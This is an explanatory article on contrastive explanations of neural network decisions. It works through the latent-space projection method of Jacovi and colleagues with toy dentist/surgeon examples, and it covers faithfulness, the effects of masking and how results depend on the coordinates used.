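# Contrastive explanations of neural network decisions by projection in latent space

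## Explaining a decision against an alternative

A contrastive explanation explains why one outcome occurred rather than a named alternative. In research on neural networks, the outcome is usually the class that a classifier assigns to an input, such as the profession it assigns to a biography. The explanation identifies the words, or more abstract properties of the input, that favoured this class over the alternative. Changing the alternative changes the explanation, even though the input, the network and its output stay the same.

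*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) illustrates contrastive explanation with an entry from BIOS, a collection of short biographies labelled by profession. The entry describes a Dr. Ismaili who has 25 years of experience, works with a medical centre in Arlington, counts oral and maxillofacial surgery among his specialties and speaks English. The label is "dentist", and almost anything medical in the text could explain it. The title, the medical centre and the surgery also explain why the label is "dentist" rather than "accountant", because an accountant's biography would rarely contain them. Most of this evidence does not explain why the label is "dentist" rather than "surgeon", because surgeons also have the title and the medical centre, and the word "surgery" if anything favours "surgeon". The remaining evidence for "dentist" is that this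 surgery concerns the mouth and jaw.

The outcome that needs explaining ("dentist") is the fact, and the alternative ("accountant" or "surgeon") is the foil.

### Causes that make a difference

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton defended a causal model of explanation, in which we explain an event by giving its cause. But every event has many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person asking. Lipton's later essay *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for keeping no food reserves. Both are right, because the peasant has in mind why there was famine this year rather than in other years, while the official has in mind why there was famine in India rather than in other countries.

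Lipton's Difference Condition requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite both a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of ...". For example, Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, if Jones did not also have the disease.

Lipton's condition rules out some causes that David Lewis's rival account accepts. Lewis required a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened. He used the example of why he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash passes his test, but his wish to be among friends fails it, since he had friends in Oxford as well. Lipton then supposes that Oxford had also invited him. Monash's invitation still passes Lewis's test, because it would never have brought him to Oxford, but it no longer explains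 the choice. Lipton's condition correctly rules it out, because Oxford had sent an invitation too. It is easy to make a similar mistake with a classifier. We cannot explain why the output was "dentist" rather than "surgeon" by saying that "Dr." raised the score for "dentist" until we have checked that it did not raise the score for "surgeon" by as much.

Lipton's condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones, but the question about Dr. Ismaili concerns one text and two possible labels. Lipton also left open what an explanation requires when there are several differences and some work against each other, as is normal in a neural network. Jacovi and colleagues handle this second problem by ranking words and concepts by how much each one contributes to the choice of the fact over the foil.

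*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought these ideas to computer scientists. The review, published in a journal in 2019, drew on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its first listed finding is that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, rather than opening the window, or rather than letting Michael open it. "Because she was hot" answers the first question, but it doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would be a reason for either. The review became the standard reference. In *Contrastive Explanations of NLP Models*, a talk on natural language processing (NLP), Marasović listed seven papers on the subject from 2020 and 2021 and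 remarked that almost all of them begin by citing it.

Not everyone accepts that every why-question has an implicit foil. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, holding that people often ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and typically ask contrastive questions when something has surprised them. Gijsbers (2018) treats it as debatable whether the thing explained is a contrast at all. Contrastive explanations of models can be useful even if some why-questions have no foil. A user who expected a different label already has that label in mind as a foil, and a developer investigating an error has the correct label.

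### Why use it on models

Jacovi and colleagues give two reasons for explaining a decision against an alternative, and they illustrate both with a hiring decision. A company hires Person X, and the causes include X's degree, X's experience and the fact that X applied. If the question is why the company hired X rather than rejecting X, the application is irrelevant, because X could not have been rejected without applying. If the question is why the company hired X rather than Person Y, a degree that both hold is also irrelevant. The first reason is that contrast reduces the causes to a number that a person can take in. This may help more with a neural network than with a hiring committee, since a complete account of a network's output would include millions of arithmetic steps. The second is that the explainer has less to do, because finding the difference between two outcomes does not require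 finding every cause of either. Miller adds that systems lose this advantage when they answer a contrastive question with two complete explanations, one for each outcome, and leave the reader to compare them.

The other reason is that readers may misunderstand an explanation that doesn't state its foil. If people tend to hear explanations as contrastive, a reader who sees a few highlighted words will supply a foil, and it may be the wrong one. Someone who takes the highlights on Dr. Ismaili's biography as reasons against "surgeon", when they actually separate "dentist" from professions in general, will form a false belief about the model. Stating the foil means readers don't have to guess it, but somebody has to choose it. Miller points out that the obvious default, "rather than not P", doesn't help, because answering it means listing all the causes of P again.

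Both reasons are about the reader. Whether readers really do better with a stated foil is a question for experiments.

### From an input to a probability

A contrastive method must find the difference between two outcomes somewhere inside the model, and the last step of a classifier is the natural place to look. Most of the network is an encoder, a series of layers that turns the input into a list of numbers called the hidden representation, h. The encoder is followed by a single linear layer, which holds one list of weights for each class, of the same length as h. To score a class, the layer multiplies that class's weights by h entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the class's logit. If the weight lists are the rows of a matrix W, all the logits together are z = Wh. The BIOS classifier in the 2021 paper distinguishes 27 professions, so it produces 27 logits for every biography.

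Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here K is the number of classes, and exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. In a made-up case with three classes, "dentist" has a logit of 4, "surgeon" 3 and "accountant" −1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, so the classifier outputs "dentist".

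Softmax is convenient for contrastive questions because the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other. In the example, "dentist" is e times as probable as "surgeon" because its logit is higher by one. Adding a fourth profession would lower both probabilities but leave their ratio unchanged. The difference between the fact's logit and the foil's is the logit margin, and the method of Jacovi and colleagues keeps only the component of h on which this margin depends.

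A language model that writes text ends in the same way. Its classes are the tokens of its vocabulary, which are words and pieces of words, so K is in the tens of thousands or more. The model repeats the whole calculation for each token it adds. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, one can ask why the model continued with "are" rather than "is". The token it produced is the fact and the other is the foil.

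### Two neighbours with similar names

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for another outcome to occur. In an example from Marasović, a model reads a letter in which the writer promises to meet Ann and her children at the train station, and it has to choose how they will travel to the writer's home. It chooses "by train". An automatic editing method then looks for a small change to the letter that makes the model choose "on foot", and finds one in which the writer meets them at "your home on foot". The edited letter shows one change that produces the other answer, and there may be many others. A contrastive explanation, in the sense used here, instead identifies which parts of the original letter favoured "by train" over "on foot".

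Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, define contrastive explanations in formal logic. Such an explanation must answer both "why P?" and "why not Q?" in formulas of matching structure, with whatever the two cases share moved into a common part. If the question is why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" belongs in the common part because it is true of both. Usage in the field is looser. Geibinger and colleagues note that work on logic-based explanation often calls a minimal change of input a "contrastive explanation", and Marasović also counts the edited letter as contrastive, along with free-text explanations and the vectors of the 2021 paper. The word "counterfactual" also has two uses. In the study of causes it refers to a situation in which the supposed cause is missing, and some authors also apply it to the foil, an outcome that did not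 happen. The 2021 method involves both, because it removes a word or concept to see how the balance between fact and foil changes.

Contrastive learning trains an encoder by pulling the representations of similar examples together and pushing those of dissimilar ones apart. It does not explain decisions, so it is unrelated to contrastive explanation.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation of a model can be good in some ways and not others. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with the reasons people themselves give.

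It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. For example, a separate text generator can be trained on explanations that people wrote and then attached to a classifier. Its output will sound like a human reason, but nothing ties it to what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this dangerous when the explanation could affect an important decision, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying reasons to be the model's own. They also call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020).

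A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. If a classifier had learned to output "dentist" whenever a biography mentions Arlington, an explanation that highlighted "Arlington" would be faithful, but most readers would think it absurd. A faithful explanation may even be unreadable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers systems in which one component puts a network's internal state into words and another rebuilds the state from those words. In principle, the text could be a private code that lets the second component rebuild the state perfectly but means nothing to a person.

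Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, define simulatability as the degree to which explanations help someone predict the model's outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that this help must be measured against predictions made without an explanation, because people can often guess the output from the input alone.

Researchers disagree about how simulatability relates to faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which a human or a language model predicts the model's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg are more wary of inferring faithfulness from how well users perform. To show why, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon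 learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

Poché and colleagues found something close to this in practice, using language models in place of human users. In one test, these simulators had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described "dentist" by terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another by "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs against the class. Both got the same average score of 0.712, probably because the simulators mostly classified the biographies themselves. When the researchers replaced the class names with neutral labels to prevent this, a dummy explanation scored highest, although it only named the class behind the label and contained no information about the model. These results count against a particular automated test, and human readers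 may behave differently, but they show that a good score for prediction does not establish faithfulness.

Faithfulness has no direct test, since nobody has an independent record of a network's reasons to compare the explanation with. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to judge it does not help, because people can only say whether an explanation looks right to them. Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and seeing whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these checks rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be found strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so must leave something out. They would rather ask how faithful a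 method is for a particular model, task and set of inputs.

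## How the projection method works

Jacovi and colleagues presented their method in November 2021 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. The method isolates the part of the hidden representation that separates the fact from the foil. It then changes something about the input and measures how far the balance between the two outcomes shifts.

A made-up classifier, small enough to work through by hand, can illustrate both steps. Its hidden representation has only three entries, which stand for how strongly a biography suggests medicine ("medical"), dental work ("teeth") and operating on patients ("operating"). Real networks have hundreds of entries or more, and usually nobody can say what a single entry stands for. One biography produces h = (3, 2, 1), and the last layer holds these weights:

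- dentist: (2, 1, 0)
- surgeon: (2, 0, 1)
- accountant: (−1, 0, 0)

The logit for "dentist" is 2·3 + 1·2 + 0·1 = 8. The same calculation gives 7 for "surgeon" and −3 for "accountant", so the classifier outputs "dentist", with a probability of about 0.73. The medical feature contributes six of the eight points for "dentist", so someone who looked only at that score would name it as the main reason for the decision.

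### The contrastive direction

The question is why the output was "dentist" rather than "surgeon", so the quantity to explain is the difference between their logits. Each logit is a weight vector multiplied by the same h, which means that the two weight vectors can be subtracted before multiplying:

w_fact·h − w_foil·h = (w_fact − w_foil)·h = u·h

The vector u = w_fact − w_foil is the contrastive direction, and u·h is the logit margin. The fact has a higher logit than the foil exactly when u·h is positive.

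When "dentist" is contrasted with "surgeon", u = (2, 1, 0) − (2, 0, 1) = (0, 1, −1). The medical feature has a weight of 0 because its weight is 2 for both professions. The teeth feature counts for "dentist" and the operating feature counts against it. The margin is 2 − 1 = 1, the difference between the logits 8 and 7. When "dentist" is contrasted with "accountant", u = (2, 1, 0) − (−1, 0, 0) = (3, 1, 0). The medical feature has the largest weight, the operating feature has a weight of 0, and the margin is 9 + 2 = 11.

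### Projecting the representation

Jacovi and colleagues then project h onto u, which means that they keep only the component of h that lies along this direction:

C(h) = u(u·h)/(u·u)

Dividing by u·u, the squared length of u, keeps a longer u from giving a longer projection. Against "surgeon", u·h is 1 and u·u is 2, so C(h) is half of u, or (0, 0.5, −0.5). Subtracting this from h leaves (3, 1.5, 1.5), the part the projection discards.

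Discarding so much of h is legitimate because the discarded part contributes equally to both logits. In the example, the discarded part gives "dentist" and "surgeon" the same score, 2·3 + 1·1.5 = 7.5. The projection adds 0.5 to the score for "dentist" and subtracts 0.5 from the score for "surgeon", which restores the original logits of 8 and 7. The same holds for any vector v orthogonal to u. Since u is the difference between the two weight vectors, u·v = 0 means that w_fact·v = w_foil·v, so changing h in the direction of v changes both logits by the same amount.

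The discarded part may still strongly affect the classifier's scores. In this example, it is why "dentist" and "surgeon" both score far higher than "accountant", which scores −3. With "accountant" as the foil, the projection is instead (3.3, 1.1, 0), which restores much of what the comparison with "surgeon" discarded.

The name "contrastive projection" also refers to a method that compares two inputs, whereas the 2021 method compares two possible outputs for a single input. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) takes the difference between the hidden states that a language model produces for two closely matched prompts, such as "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", and uses the model's output weights to convert it into a list of tokens. The list shows how the model's internal representations of the two prompts differ.

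The projection alone does not explain the decision to a reader. C(h) is always a multiple of u, so once the two outcomes are fixed, the only information in it is the margin. A biography with h = (0, 1, 0), which suggests only teeth, also has a margin of 1 over "surgeon", so it has the same projection as the original. The entries of C(h) also don't measure what each feature contributed. The entry for teeth is 0.5, although teeth added 2 to the margin, and the entry for operating is −0.5, although operating subtracted 1. To find out which parts of the input moved the decision, one has to change them.

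### The contrastive effect

The second half of the method starts with the analyst listing candidate reasons, which may be highlights (words or spans of the text) or concepts, such as gender. Only reasons on this list can appear in the explanation. The analyst removes each candidate in turn, has the model compute new scores, and compares the fact's position relative to the foil before and after the removal. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, describe the procedure in much the same order, with the analyst erasing a feature, projecting the representation into the space that separates the two classes, and comparing their probabilities with those from the unedited input.

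The comparison uses the fact's share of the probability that fact and foil hold together:

share = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil)

The contrastive effect is the share before the intervention minus the share after it. A positive effect means that the removed candidate supported the fact over the foil, and a negative effect means that it supported the foil over the fact. An effect of zero means that the candidate made no difference to this choice, either because the model did not use it or because it supported both outcomes equally.

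Limiting the sum to two outcomes keeps the rest of the classes out of the result. This is necessary after a projection, because C(h) preserves only the margin between fact and foil. Passing (0, 0.5, −0.5) through the last layer gives logits of 0.5 for "dentist", −0.5 for "surgeon" and 0 for "accountant". Softmax over all three would give "accountant" a probability of 0.31, when the real classifier gave it about 0.00001. The share is unaffected by this, since it depends on the margin alone:

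share = 1 / (1 + exp(−u·h))

The projection does not change the margin, so the share is the same whether it is calculated from h or from C(h). Any contrastive effect must therefore come from removing a candidate, not from the projection itself.

With a margin of 1, "dentist" has 0.73 of the combined probability of "dentist" and "surgeon". Setting the teeth entry to zero changes h to (3, 0, 1) and the margin to −1. The share falls to 0.27, an effect of about 0.46, and the classifier would output "surgeon". Removing the medical feature leaves the margin at 1, so the effect is 0. Removing the operating feature raises the margin to 2 and the share to 0.88, an effect of about −0.15.

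The same three removals give different results when "dentist" is contrasted with "accountant". "Dentist" starts with a share of 0.99998. Removing the medical feature cuts the margin from 11 to 2 and the share to 0.88, an effect of about 0.12. Removing the teeth feature cuts the margin only to 9, which lowers the share by about 0.0001.

| Feature removed | Margin over "surgeon" | Effect | Margin over "accountant" | Effect |
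|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | | 11 | |
| medical | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |
| teeth | −1 | 0.46 | 9 | 0.0001 |
| operating | 2 | −0.15 | 11 | 0 |

The effects of individual candidates do not add up to their joint effect. Removing both the medical and teeth features lowers the margin over "accountant" to 0 and the share to 0.5. The joint effect is 0.50, about four times the sum of the two separate effects, because either feature alone keeps "dentist" well ahead. A phrase therefore has to be tested as a whole. Jacovi and colleagues test single words and two-word spans as highlights.

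### Masking words

In the example, we could remove a feature by setting one number to zero. A word in a real text has no single entry like this, because the encoder combines it with all the other words, and its influence may reach every part of h. Jacovi and colleagues therefore replace the word in the text with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word, and run the encoder again. This gives a new hidden representation, and they use the same u to compute a new margin.

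Concepts need a different intervention because a property such as gender may be spread over names, pronouns and many other cues. The method edits h itself, using null-space projection to remove the directions from which a concept can be read.

The choice of placeholder matters because a network may respond to how unusual the altered text is, as well as to the missing word. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use the example of a film review that reads "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier gave the positive class a probability of 0.979. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, which normally only fills up short inputs, the probability fell to 0.890, even though a comma has little to do with whether a review is positive. Kim and colleagues attribute such falls to the input being out of distribution, meaning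 unlike anything in the training data, since networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

Jacovi and colleagues give this problem as their reason for using models pretrained on masked text. Such a model learns its general knowledge of language from passages in which some words are replaced by mask tokens, by predicting those words from the rest. A biography with one masked word should then resemble the model's pretraining data, and any change in the output should be due to the missing word.

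This defence covers the pretraining but not the fine-tuning, the further training that turns the language model into a classifier of professions. Fine-tuning normally uses complete texts. Kim and colleagues left the mask token out of their comparison because, they said, it would obviously cause the same problem, since it never appears while the classifier is being trained. Instead, they replaced each word with many plausible substitutes and averaged the predictions, weighting each substitute by the probability a language model assigned it in that position. This avoids a placeholder but requires many more runs of the classifier for each word.

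Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use a simple case to explain what goes wrong with masking. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains its decisions by masking. Masking turns every input into the same lone mask token, and the model never learned from the fine-tuning data what to output for it. That output depends largely on the model's starting weights and on chance events in training, yet it is used to compute every word's importance score. People who read the scores expect them to reflect what the model learned from data. To fix this, Hase and colleagues add a copy of each training example with most of its words removed, keeping the original label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

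Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, measured the problem on RoBERTa, a widely used model pretrained on masked text. When they masked every word of the input after ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa did worse than if it had always guessed the most common class, so its pretraining had not prepared the classifier for such inputs. They fixed this by masking a random proportion of the words in half of each training batch. This did not reduce performance on complete texts, and in a statistical test, masked inputs were consistently in line with the training data only after this change.

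Masking one or two words in a biography changes it much less than masking all of them, so the distortion in the 2021 experiments was probably smaller too, though not necessarily zero. If a mask token only makes the classifier a little less confident, the margin shrinks and a neutral word appears to support the fact. In the example with "surgeon", a fall in the margin from 1 to 0.8 would give such a word an effect of 0.04. This error matters little when the leading candidate scores 0.46. It matters more for candidates with small effects, whose order may be unreliable unless fine-tuning included masked texts.

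### Ranking reasons and ranking foils

Jacovi and colleagues use the contrastive effect to rank candidate reasons for a fixed foil, or to rank foils for a fixed reason.

When the foil is "surgeon", the features in the example rank as teeth (0.46), medical (0) and operating (−0.15). A user who expected "surgeon" learns that the dental evidence was decisive against it and that the evidence of operating favored it. When the foil is "accountant", the medical feature ranks first at 0.12 and the others have almost no effect.

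An analyst can also start with one feature, such as a word in the text, and ask which alternatives it helped to rule out. In the example, the teeth feature has an effect of 0.46 against "surgeon" and 0.0001 against "accountant", so it mainly helped distinguish "dentist" from "surgeon". The medical feature has no effect against "surgeon" and an effect of 0.12 against "accountant".

A ranking of foils shows what a feature is important for, which an ordinary importance score leaves out. Removing the medical feature lowers the probability of "dentist" from 0.73 to 0.67, which suggests only that the feature is mildly important. The probabilities of "dentist" and "surgeon" fall in the same proportion, and "accountant" gains all the lost probability, rising from almost nothing to 0.09. BIOS has 27 professions, so each word has 26 possible foils to rank. A word could matter against two or three related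 professions but not the others, or about equally against all of them.

Comparisons across foils need some care because the effect depends on the starting share. Removing "teeth" lowers the margin by 2 against either foil, but it barely changes the share against "accountant" because "dentist" was already so far ahead. A foil can therefore rank low either because the word did little to separate the two outcomes or because other evidence already strongly favored one of them.

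The number of model runs grows with the length of the text. A biography of 100 words needs 200 runs: one on the original, 100 with a single word masked and 99 with a pair of neighbouring words masked. Extra foils add little computation, since each run produces the logits of all 27 professions and a new foil requires only another subtraction. Yin and Neubig warn that methods of this kind may become intractable when inputs are long and there are many foils, as with language models. Even when the computation is feasible, tens of thousands of rankings are too many for a person to read, so in practice someone has to choose which foils are worth asking about.

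### One foil and one layer

The method handles one foil at a time because it defines u as the difference between two weight vectors. Someone who wants to know why the biography was labelled "dentist" rather than "surgeon" or "accountant" gets two directions, (0, 1, −1) and (3, 1, 0), and two rankings with different features in first place. The formulas include no rule for merging them, and Jacovi and colleagues leave explanations against several foils to future work.

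Another approach merges the foils in advance by contrasting the chosen class with a weighted sum of all the others. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examined a method of this type and found that when no small group of classes dominates the prediction, the contributions of the alternatives tend to cancel one another. The weighted sum then approaches zero, leaving something close to the ordinary, non-contrastive explanation. The review describes using a single foil after an error, by comparing the correct class with the one the model chose, as more promising.

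The method is also restricted to the last layer. The subtraction that defines u works because only one linear layer separates h from the logits. Earlier in the network, the representation still has to pass through nonlinear layers, and the change that would favour "dentist" over "surgeon" may differ from one text to the next. Subtracting one weight vector from another at that depth therefore could not give a direction that holds for every input.

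Masking partly makes up for this, since the altered text passes through the whole network and the effect includes whatever the encoder did with the missing word. But the encoder's processing appears only as a difference between two values of h. If masking "oral" in Dr. Ismaili's biography lowers the margin of "dentist" over "surgeon", the model may have treated "oral" as direct evidence for dentistry, or it may have used the word to interpret "surgery" a few words later as a dental specialty. The contrastive effect could be the same in both cases.

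## What the algebra establishes and what it does not

Several questions about the method can be answered from its formulas, without any experiment. Jacovi and colleagues give some of the answers, and papers on other problems prove more. The rest follow from the published definitions in a line or two of algebra, and a few of these last answers change how one should read the 2021 results.

### The comparison does the contrastive work

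The projection preserves the logit margin, a result included in the 2021 paper. When Jacovi and colleagues try the projection alone as an intervention, they note that it "precisely maintains contrastive behavior", so the contrastive effect would always be zero. In a footnote, they slightly overstate the result by claiming that discarding the orthogonal directions does not influence the two logits, when it preserves only the difference between them.

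The fact's share depends only on the margin, through the sigmoid function. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) prove the equivalent statement for language models in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities (the log-odds) is a linear function of the hidden representation.

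One could therefore get the same contrastive effects without the projection, which the 2021 paper does not mention. For masked words, an analyst can compute the margin without h, as log p_fact − log p_foil, so the measure works on any model that returns those two probabilities.

The same reasoning applies to a comparison that Jacovi and colleagues make in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. For several of their model's errors, they list the top contrastive highlight for each foil next to a "non-contrastive" highlight, which they describe as the result of masking without the projection. The highlights sometimes differ, but the projection can't be the reason, because it doesn't change any effect. The two kinds of highlight must be based on different scores, and an explanation is contrastive because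 it is restricted to a fact and one named foil, not because of the projection.

The projection does change the result once other classes enter the calculation. Jacovi and colleagues compare the probabilities of all 27 professions before and after the projection, using a symmetrized Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as two sets of probabilities move apart. For "attorney" predictions, it averages 2.195 when the foil is "paralegal" and 0.528 when the foil is "dj". The made-up classifier shows a similar difference, with about 3.2 against "surgeon" and 0.002 against "accountant". Projecting against "surgeon" discards the medical evidence, which was all that kept the probability of "accountant" low. The divergence therefore measures how much the discarded part matters to the whole prediction, but it doesn't explain why the classifier predicted the fact rather than the foil.

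### A long vector with one number in it

Jacovi and colleagues call the projected vector an explanation in the form of a dense representation, but the only information it contains is the margin.

A list of the products u_i·h_i, each entry of h times its weight in u, would be more informative. In the dentist example, these products are 0, 2 and −1, the amounts that the three features contribute to the margin over "surgeon".

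The lack of other information in C(h) also limits what anyone could learn by training a second classifier on the projected vectors. Such a classifier could tell men's biographies from women's only if the margin between the two professions tends to differ between men and women.

### Adding the same vector to every class

The best formal argument for explaining a margin rather than a single logit starts with adding the same vector c to every row of W. This changes every logit by c·h, but softmax is unaffected by a change that all logits share, so every probability stays the same for every input.

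Take c = (−2, 0, 4) in the made-up classifier. The weights become:

- dentist: (0, 1, 4)
- surgeon: (0, 0, 5)
- accountant: (−3, 0, 4)

The logits for h = (3, 2, 1) are now 6, 5 and −5, which give the same probabilities as 8, 7 and −3. The medical feature's contribution to the "dentist" logit has dropped from six of the eight points to none, and the operating feature now contributes four of the six. If we explained that logit alone, operating on patients would be the main reason for "dentist". The contrastive directions are unchanged. Against "surgeon", u is still (0, 1, −1), because c cancels in the subtraction.

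Attribution researchers noticed this problem early. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out that an input with the same weight for every class does not affect the softmax output, and proposes subtracting the average weight over all classes. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) uses the same argument to motivate contrastive explanations of image classifiers.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on VGG19, an image classifier. They added the same term to all its logits, equal to ten times the summed activity at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. The term varied from image to image, but the classifier's outputs did not change. In one photograph, Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heatmap of the regions supporting a class, had marked the football. Applied to the logit of the altered network, it marked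 the upper left corner instead, and it did so again for the class "maze". Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. A heatmap of the difference between two logits would also have stayed the same, because the added term cancels.

Lerma and Lucas argue that training would not remove such a term from a real network, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. Their argument can be extended for the last layer. The loss gradients of the rows of W add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average row at its random initial value, and the part of a logit that comes from that average reflects chance.

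In practice this part may be small, because an average over many small random weights is close to zero. Each logit then already measures a class against the average of all classes. This would explain why subtracting the average explanation of the other classes leaves a heatmap almost unchanged, which Wang and Wang observed and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* confirms. Wang and Wang themselves attribute it to cancellation among the 199 other bird species and to the division by 199. So the explanation of a single logit is often less arbitrary than the altered VGG19 suggests, but its implicit foil is the average class, which few users would have chosen.

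### The same network in other coordinates

A second undetectable change affects the projection itself. Multiplying every hidden representation by an invertible matrix A, and every row of W by the inverse transpose of A, leaves every product w·h unchanged, and therefore all the logits. Park and colleagues use this to show that training does not determine the geometry of a language model's representations. The training objective depends on the representations only through the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer the usual lengths and angles over those of another coordinate system.

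An orthogonal projection depends on which directions are at right angles, and rescaling a feature can change that. In the dentist example, suppose we record the teeth feature in units half as large. The biography becomes h = (3, 4, 1), the teeth weight for "dentist" becomes 0.5, and the margin over "surgeon" is still 1. But u becomes (0, 0.5, −1) and the projection becomes (0, 0.4, −0.8). In the old units, this projection is (0, 0.2, −0.8) instead of the original (0, 0.5, −0.5). The probability of "accountant" after the projection is 0.37 instead of 0.31. The divergences that Jacovi and colleagues report therefore depend on the coordinates in which their network happens to store its representations.

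The effect of masking a word does not depend on the coordinates, because it uses only the margins before and after. The effect of removing a concept does, because null-space projection, which removes the directions from which a concept can be read, again requires right angles. Suppose the sum of the medical and teeth entries indicates a concept called "health care". Removing it from h = (3, 2, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), with a margin of −1.5 over "surgeon" and a contrastive effect of 0.55. If we remove the same concept after halving the units for teeth, the margin is 0 and the effect is 0.23. The concept is unreadable in both cases, but the two removals take away different amounts of dental evidence. The size of a concept's effect, and sometimes its sign, can therefore depend partly on the coordinates. This calculation follows from the formulas but does not appear in the 2021 paper.

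Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace such problems to treating weights and representations as the same kind of object because a computer stores both as lists of equal length. Weights such as u map a representation h to a number, u·h, which doesn't require defining angles. C(h) instead uses u as a vector in the space of representations, which requires choosing a geometry.

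Yao and colleagues accept the reply that a trained network comes with one particular set of coordinates, whose geometry is a fact about that network. But a researcher who attributes the geometry to anything more general than one training run must show that it is stable across runs, and they say researchers rarely do this.

Park and colleagues propose a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and the gender it refers to, lie at right angles. They estimate it from the covariance of the model's output weights over the vocabulary. Their conditions don't fully determine the geometry, so they choose the simplest case. Yao and colleagues report an objection by Golechha and others that near-right angles are common in high-dimensional spaces anyway and that this kind of rescaling can create them. Without an agreed geometry, results that depend only on u·h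 are more reliable than results that depend on C(h).

### Large margins and small effects

The sigmoid is steep near a margin of zero and almost flat far from it. The same loss of evidence therefore has very different contrastive effects, depending on where the margin starts:

| Margin before removal | Margin after removal | Contrastive effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.04 |
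| 11 | 9 | 0.0001 |

This does not change the ranking of words within one text against one foil, because all the candidates start from the same share and a larger fall in the margin always means a larger fall in the share. It becomes a problem when an analyst compares foils or averages over texts. If removing a word lowers the margin by 2 in each of two biographies, one starting at a margin of 1 and the other at 11, the average fall in the share is 0.23, and almost all of it comes from the first biography.

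Jacovi and colleagues rank foils across the BIOS data. Masking names and pronouns in biographies that the model labels "paralegal" has an average effect of 10.5 percentage points against "attorney" and 0.019 points against "composer". These effects alone can't show whether names and pronouns do little to separate paralegals from composers or whether the rest of the text had already excluded "composer". The average change in the margin could distinguish the two without further runs of the model.

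The small number is right if the analyst wants to know whether the decision could have changed without the word, since the foil was never close to being chosen. The margin is the better measure of how much evidence the word supplied.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, recommend explaining logits for this reason. In their example, a logit is the sum of two inputs. When one input is 50 and the other 0, the first gets all the credit for raising the sigmoid output from 0.5 to nearly 1. When both are 100, the output is still nearly 1 and the inputs split the credit, so the first gets half as much as before even though it contributes twice as much to the logit.

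*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to copying internal activity from one run of a model into another, recommends the logit difference for similar reasons. It explains that the logit difference, unlike probabilities, is mostly a linear function of the model's internal state. The difference also cancels anything that raises both answers equally, such as a component that favours both "Mary" and "John" when the task is to choose between them.

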